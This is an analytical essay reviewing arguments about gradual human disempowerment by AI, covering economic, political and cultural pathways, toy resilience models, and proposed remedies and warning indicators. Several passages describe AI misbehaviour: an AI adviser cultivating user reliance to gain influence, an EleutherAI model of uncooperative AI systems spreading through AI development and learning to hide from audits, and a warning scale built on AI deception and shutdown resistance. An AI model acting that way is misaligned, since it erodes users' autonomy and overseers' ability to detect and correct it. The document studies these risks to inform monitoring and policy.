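People who no longer earn wages could still live on what they own. Davidson points out that if AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earn wages, those wages may fall to the cost of running them, because anyone can make more copies, and governments can tax whatever is left. This is a strong reply to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose its income, but it gives much less assurance that a family with no savings would have enough to live on.

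Kulveit's side replies that property rights protect owners only as far as the state enforces them, and that a pensioner who loses all their savings, unlike a worker, can't earn more. It adds that choosing investments is hard when the economy is changing quickly. The paper cites the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to industrialists. AI investment managers would help people invest well if they were trustworthy.

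Another reply was that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic has since listed its shares, in November 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. The listing removed the legal barrier for Anthropic, but people still need savings to buy shares.

Kulveit also argues that formal rights can outlast real power. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, yet the king has almost no say in how much it collects or how the government spends it. Another participant in the discussion objected that British kings hadn't lost their power quietly. Parliament's side fought Charles I and beheaded him, and James II lost the throne in a revolution. That history looks more like a takeover, after which later kings gave way peacefully.

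Votes might protect people who own nothing, because a majority could tax AI and share out the proceeds. *Token Taxes* proposes taxing the use of AI before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But a state living on AI taxes resembles the rentier state the paper warns about. A tax that gave each citizen shares might be safer than one that paid for benefits, because a government can let benefits shrink by doing nothing but would have to take the shares away.

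Davidson's other main hope is truthful AI advisers, which could warn people that they were about to lose control and help them bargain with one another. Kulveit and colleagues recommend AI delegates that would argue for people's interests at machine speed. But good advice doesn't guarantee action. Scientists have warned governments in detail about climate change for decades, and governments still do much less than the scientists recommend.

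An AI adviser can also gain control over the person it advises. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who follows an AI's recommendation with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. This reliance, ε, grows with use and fades with disuse. If it rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the adviser's share of decisions grows from one in ten to six in ten. The adviser can therefore gain more influence later by using some of its current influence to encourage reliance.

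The model leaves out an important use of advice, which is to gain information without giving up the decision. For example, a driver whose navigation system suggests an unusual turn may guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Advisers are only as helpful as they are honest, so they are a good answer to competition among faithful systems but a much weaker one to systems that are only partially safe. Claude's users tended to approve of conversations that risked distorting their judgement, so the market may not reward the advisers that would protect users best.

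### Slow adoption and missing steps

This argument assumes that AI will widely replace people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that to take decades. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and getting organisations to change how they work, which is slow. Electric generators were common for nearly 40 years before they raised productivity much, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their staff.

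Safety concerns slow adoption further. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to move to new tasks as machines take over old ones. They forecast that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI, and that control will stay mainly with people and organisations.

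Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on use is now old. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption in software has been much faster since then, as at the company He and colleagues studied. But Demirer and colleagues found that releases lagged far behind the growth in code, the kind of delay Narayanan and Kapoor predict.

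Slow adoption would give people time to react and is a good argument against any scenario that unfolds in a few years, but it doesn't show that the process would stop. Kulveit and colleagues set no deadline, and Narayanan and Kapoor decline to predict what comes after the world they describe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the related criticism that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress.

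Davidson adds that people can study and fix a slow danger as it appears, with powerful AI to help. This is true as long as they keep the means to act. A union can win a strike while the employer needs its members, but it has much less chance ten years after the employer has replaced them. So people can reasonably leave the details of a response until later, but giving up bargaining power in the meantime makes less sense.

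Another common complaint is that the steps are too vague. One online critic finds such accounts hand-wavy, sees many possible worlds in which AI improves coordination and leaves people better off, and asks for a clear model of the factors that determine whether this happens. The critic argues that if such factors exist, somebody should be able to turn them into a benchmark. Davidson similarly wants concrete cases in which the incentive to harm people, for example by ceasing to grow food, would be strong enough to overcome aligned AI, human wealth and formal political power combined.

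The most damaging objection is that the paper names dozens of pressures but doesn't give the size of any, and it leaves the tipping points in these systems as a question for future research. It could therefore be right about the direction of every pressure and still be wrong about the outcome. One useful test would be whether companies that remove people from their decisions keep outperforming similar companies that don't. If keeping people involved costs little, or pays for itself by catching mistakes, the argument's central pressure is weak.

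### What Kulveit and colleagues would do

The first of the paper's four kinds of remedy is measurement. Governments could record AI's share of GDP separately from that of other capital, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. They could also track how complicated laws are becoming, as a sign of whether people can still understand them.

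A second group of proposals would limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets or taxing AI revenue progressively. Kulveit and colleagues regard these limits mainly as stopgaps, because each one gives up some of AI's benefits, and the more it gives up, the more companies gain by evading it. A country that adopts strict limits alone may also fall behind countries that don't.

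Other measures would instead strengthen people's influence, through faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI delegates, better forecasting, and rules that make AI's work understandable. The last proposal in "Gradual Disempowerment" is research into "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems serving human values. The paper acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

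Davidson objects that if there were strong evidence that AI was deeply aligned, it would be a mistake to keep people in jobs and decisions that AI could handle better, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. That is a fair point about a world with such evidence, but while AI is only partially safe, people's ability to refuse and to take work back is worth some sacrifice to keep. Measurement is the easiest place to begin because it takes few resources, and it would also help answer the complaint about missing steps.

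### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, the companies building AI argued publicly about ceding decisions to it. Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, gave a lecture at Harvard in October against what he called the "silent consensus", a belief within the industry that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force of society. Ball (2026) published the lecture the following month as an essay, *The Silent Consensus*, and presented it as a personal view.

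Ball's main evidence was the labour market. He argued that people who hold the consensus would have expected AI as capable as today's to cause far more joblessness than it has. That counts against the faster scenarios, but it is weaker evidence against Kulveit and colleagues, whose wage model also predicts good years before the bad ones. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball conceded that if autonomous AI companies start to beat human competitors, many basic principles of liberalism may have to go.

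*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published on 25 November, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once that is safe. It cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that people would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had recently spoken in support of human control, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

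Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that handing government to AI would be "a terrible idea", but that letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish is a different matter (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). He would accept limits on AI that builds the next generation of AI too autonomously, and he thought some uses might need to slow down or stop while people adapt to losing jobs. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed about the slogans. Axios, which published the original article, stands by it.

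The two sides disagree less than their quarrel suggests. Castro (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". All of these companies sell products that automate more and more work, and none of their leaders proposes letting AI govern.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is sensible, but it protects only people's explicit influence. A country could forbid AI to make any political decision and still automate its drivers, scientists and programmers until the government no longer needed most of its citizens. The limits he suggests would slow this down but not change the outcome. His remark about weapons comes closest to the process Kulveit and colleagues describe. A democracy might reasonably adopt autonomous weapons because a hostile country already had them, but its leaders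 would then command an army that couldn't refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

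## Small harms that add up, and the objection that societies respond

Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which people lose influence over institutions that may go on working well. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes another slow route to disaster, in which institutions weaken for years and then break.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. In the decisive version, a single superintelligent system causes the catastrophe abruptly. The usual example is a machine told to make paperclips that takes over the world's resources to make more of them. In the accumulative version, many ordinary AI systems each cause limited harm in one part of society. These harms worsen one another and weaken society's ability to absorb shocks and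 recover, until some event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a major effect.

### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative version with a scenario set in 2040, called "the perfect storm MISTER" after the initials of its harms. The last column of the table is partly inference, because the scenario doesn't explicitly describe each harm's effect on recovery.

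| Harm | The situation by 2040 | How it weakens resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | AI assistants tailor propaganda to each person and adjust it to their reactions | People can't agree on what is happening |
| Insecurity | Criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, small labs use AI to engineer germs, and forged messages look real | Attacks are common, and nobody can be sure who sent an instruction |
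| Surveillance and erosion of trust | Democracies monitor their citizens much as autocracies do | People censor themselves and distrust officials |
| Economic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into rival blocs | Households have little to fall back on, and countries cooperate less |
| Rights infringement | AI systems profile people unfairly, with little accountability | Victims have no reliable way to get mistakes corrected |

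None of these harms ends civilisation. The collapse comes in a chain:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, leaving billions of people in the dark.
2. Financial markets, already unstable because of AI, crash.
3. Protests and riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order.
4. Small errors in AI systems, which had hardly mattered before, grow in the turmoil and disrupt healthcare and communications.
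5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and the damage may become permanent.

The scenario relies too heavily on the blackout. A simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so the scenario doesn't show how much the earlier harms contributed. If those harms had made the world fragile, a modest shock should be enough. A more convincing version would have one region lose power for a week, then explain why a society with these five problems couldn't recover when a society without them could.

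The claim that the collapse would be permanent is also weak, because civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and cites how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. That is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but economies recovered from the pandemic, and connections also let working regions help those that have failed. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker reading that is much easier to defend, in which the accumulated harms cause a catastrophe but not an existential one.

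People can slowly lose influence without a crash. Their wishes could matter less each year while the power stayed on, markets rose and services improved. The two dangers therefore call for different precautions. Spare generators and independent payment systems would help a society survive Kasirzadeh's blackout, but they wouldn't restore people's say in how the country is run. Because few people campaign to replace a system that works, reliability might even make a slow loss of influence harder to reverse.

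### Turning the story into a chart

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, tries to make stories like these concrete enough for risk managers to use. The method splits each risk into a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event (a change in circumstances) and a consequence. For gradual loss of control, these are:

| Hazard | Event | Consequence |
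|---|---|---|
| AI systems with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | Humans lose autonomy |

A flowchart based on Kulveit and colleagues' account of the economy fills in the steps. Capable AI comes into wide use, people lose the jobs that supported them, and eventually they can't afford what they need to survive. The flowchart is meant to help find places to intervene. Chin concludes that intervening at the start would be hard because people want capable AI, so most of the effort would have to go into managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

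That is a useful conclusion, but the chart covers only the economy, not the state or culture. Chin classes the risk as non-linear, meaning feedback can turn small causes into large effects, yet the chart's path runs in one direction from capability to poverty. The chart also mixes two different endings. Chin defines gradual loss of control much as Kasirzadeh does, with a critical event that triggers the catastrophe, and offers the 2010 flash crash as a precedent, but the path through job losses has no such event. People living on generous benefits could also lose their autonomy without going hungry, so poverty isn't a good stand-in for the consequence in the table.

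Chin acknowledges that the method gives one scenario per risk and no probabilities or severities. The larger gap is that people in this scenario lose their livelihoods without fighting back, whether by striking, voting for a different government or destroying property.

### Why people might not go along with it

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, made this complaint at length in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He argues that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include only reinforcing feedback, so society in them slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He describes several social mechanisms that could change that path.

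People act on their beliefs about a technology, even when those beliefs are false. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Jedlička thinks whether the public blames AI for a round of layoffs matters more than whether AI really caused it.

Beliefs can then turn into organised action. Workers in England broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers used collective bargaining and a strike to demand protection from AI. Jedlička expects more of this because many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. People whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry could also organise, forming a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who defend it against "anti-AI radicals".

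Institutions also lead countries to develop differently, and early choices can be hard to undo, as when an 1846 law settled which railway gauge Britain would use. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's social protections might absorb job losses that would cause unrest elsewhere, while China's government could order AI deployment to slow. Disempowerment therefore seems unlikely to proceed at the same speed worldwide.

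The last mechanism is psychological. Children in one study formed strong bonds with household robots within days, and people who grow attached to AI may defend it politically. But people who feel their freedom is being restricted often try to restore it, a response psychologists call reactance. The same AI product could therefore create both supporters and opponents.

Jedlička suggests that expecting advanced AI could cause an upheaval before the AI exists. A "technological singularity" is a hypothetical threshold, such as an intelligence explosion, beyond which AI transforms the world. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden social break caused by the belief that this threshold is approaching. As in the bank run, the belief has effects whether or not it is correct. A frightened public might force a government to shut down AI laboratories, which would prevent the technological singularity.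 But the same belief could lead governments to race towards the threshold, so expectation can also act as reinforcing feedback.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives some support to the idea that societies could slow AI down. It describes public backlash, accidents, regulation and deliberate slowdown as parts of a connected system that could hold back progress, though it presents this as plausible rather than as a forecast.

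### How the defenders could reply

Jedlička overstates the case by saying that these scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries during the decline, and describes citizens who resist surveillance and governments that respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues consider protest and revolution, but think AI surveillance could prevent both. These writers expect resistance to fail or backfire, so their disagreement with Jedlička is about whether it works. The history is mixed, and Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

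A defender could also cite Subramanyam Sahoo's point in *Memetic Capture* that people may not notice a cultural loss. If they don't, boycotts, public consultations and elections would do little to prevent it. This reply doesn't apply to job losses, which people do notice.

Resistance can also do damage. In the perfect storm scenario, riots worsen the crisis. A violent conflict between AI's supporters and opponents might leave a country less able to govern AI.

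The strongest replies come from Jedlička's own concessions. A failed revolt can entrench the existing order for decades. Societies have escaped earlier technological traps, but assuming that they always will would be survivorship bias. Events could also follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any upheaval. A defender of these scenarios could add that an upheaval may come too late if people have already lost the means to make it succeed.

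The critique therefore weakens these scenarios more as forecasts than as warnings. People respond to dangers partly because somebody described them, so describing what would happen if nobody responded can be useful even if somebody probably will.

### How strong a response has to be

Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100, and the society collapses if it falls to 60. AI-related harms remove 5 points a year and ordinary repair restores 3, so resilience falls by 2 points a year and reaches 60 in 20 years. To prevent collapse, the society's response would have to stop the decline before then.

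Now suppose people respond to damage, so that repair grows by an extra amount r for every point of resilience already lost:

yearly change in R = −5 + 3 + r × (100 − R).

If r is 0.1, the extra repair reaches 2 points a year once resilience has fallen to 80. Repair then equals damage, and the decline stops. But a government may act on old information or take years to pass a law, so in the rows with a delay, the extra repair depends on how much resilience society had lost that many years earlier.

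| Extra repair per point lost | Delay | Lowest point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60 | Collapse after 20 years |
| 0.1 | None | 80 | Settles at 80 |
| 0.1 | 5 years | 79 | Settles at 80 |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 70, after 20 years | Recovers, then swings around 80 before settling |
| 0.1 | 15 years | 60, after 25 years | Collapse |
| 0.04 | None | 60 | Collapse after about 40 years |

A short delay does almost no harm, but a long one leads to collapse even when the response is just as strong. A weak response only postpones the collapse. With no delay, the response strength r must be at least 0.05 to prevent it.

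Kasirzadeh argues that a society's capacity to correct itself also shrinks as damage builds up. To model this, we can assume the extra repair is only as effective as the share of resilience that remains, so at 80 points society gets 80 per cent of it. With r at 0.1 and no delay, resilience then settles at about 72 instead of 80. The margin for error shrinks much more, because society could withstand nearly 7 points of damage a year with the full response but only about 5.4 with the weakened one, and it already suffers 5.

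Balancing feedback can stop the decline at 80 and still leave the society more exposed to an event like the blackout. It would have taken a sudden shock of 40 points to bring the society down from 100, but from 80 a shock of 20 is enough.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure a society's resilience on a single scale. The model also doesn't specify whether a protest counts as repair or damage, and much of the disagreement between Jedlička and Kasirzadeh is about this. If R stood for people's influence instead, there might be no collapse at 60 to show that something had gone wrong.

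### What an early warning could tell

A slow response matters less if the warning comes early. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, has built a model to explore whether a useful warning is possible. The model covers a narrower danger, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building new AI, and some of that work is "uncooperative". EleutherAI uses this word for behaviour that better audits would later flag as misconduct and that tends to spread to newer systems.

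The model includes feedback that limits misconduct and feedback that spreads it. People and cooperative AI systems look for misconduct and fix what they find, while uncooperative systems produce more systems like themselves and get better at hiding. Cooperative work also produces some uncooperative systems by accident.

EleutherAI's central estimate is that 5 per cent of AI's work is uncooperative today and that audits detect half of it. Under this estimate, if policy doesn't change, the uncooperative share eventually settles at about 25 per cent. EleutherAI treats 10 per cent as high risk, a somewhat arbitrary threshold. Roughly tripling monitoring, or fixing known faults six times as fast, would keep the share below 10 per cent.

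Many of the inputs are very uncertain, so EleutherAI ran the model with many combinations of them. The uncooperative share ended below 10 per cent in 35 per cent of these simulated futures. EleutherAI then tested a simple alarm that goes off if the misconduct detected by audits has risen above today's level. It checked the alarm when AI contributed as much to AI development as people did, and again when AI contributed five times as much. The table converts the published percentages into approximate numbers of futures out of 100.

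| AI's contribution, relative to people's | Detected misconduct | Ends below 10% | Ends above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | No higher than today | 12 | 8 |
| Equal | Higher than today | 23 | 57 |
| Five times | No higher than today | 18 | 5 |
| Five times | Higher than today | 17 | 60 |

The first check flags 57 of the 65 bad futures, but it also flags 23 of the 35 good ones. Of the futures it doesn't flag, two in five are still bad. The check works at all because new uncooperative systems need time to learn how to hide, so a sudden rise in misconduct is usually detected before they can conceal it. A very gradual rise is much harder to detect. For every good future, there was a bad one in which detected misconduct stayed within two percentage points of the good one's level, so EleutherAI concludes that a clean record is never proof of safety.

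The second check is more reliable, but at the pace of growth EleutherAI assumes it comes about a year later, which may be too late. Among the futures that ended with more than 20 per cent of AI's work uncooperative, the fastest quarter crossed that level within about five months of the first check. Unstable conditions make things worse, because a temporary spell that favours uncooperative systems can do lasting damage and a good spell brings little lasting benefit. In the most volatile version of the model, the share of futures that ended well fell from 35 to 20 per cent.

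EleutherAI presents this work as a proof of concept, and several inputs are little better than educated guesses. The model also holds safety effort constant, so it can't show whether societies would respond as Jedlička expects. Preparing to act quickly is the recommendation that depends least on the exact numbers, since a warning achieves nothing if the response takes years. EleutherAI also recommends keeping old models and audit tools, because newer audits tend to find more misconduct in the same model, and the difference roughly indicates how much the earlier ones missed.

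An alarm like this monitors AI systems, not the institutions that use them. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes a warning scale for policymakers that has the same limitation. The scale runs from level 0, where AI operates normally, to level 5, where people can no longer contain it, and relies on signs such as deception and resistance to shutdown. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, and warn that dangerous systems may be in use at scale by level 4. But if every AI system behaved perfectly while replacing a country's officials and workers, the scale would stay at 0.

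Sahoo's *Memetic Capture* proposes an index that comes closer to measuring people's influence. It tracks how much of a country's culture people still make, select and share with one another, and how diverse that culture remains. If any part of the index fell by more than a set number of points within 12 months, regulators would have to carry out a review. This would create balancing feedback even if the public hadn't noticed a loss. But the trigger would miss slow declines because it covers only the past year. If the threshold were five points, an index that fell by two points a year would never trigger a review, even after falling 40 points in 20 years. A fixed minimum, like the one Sahoo proposes for the diversity of AI-made culture, would catch that kind of decline.
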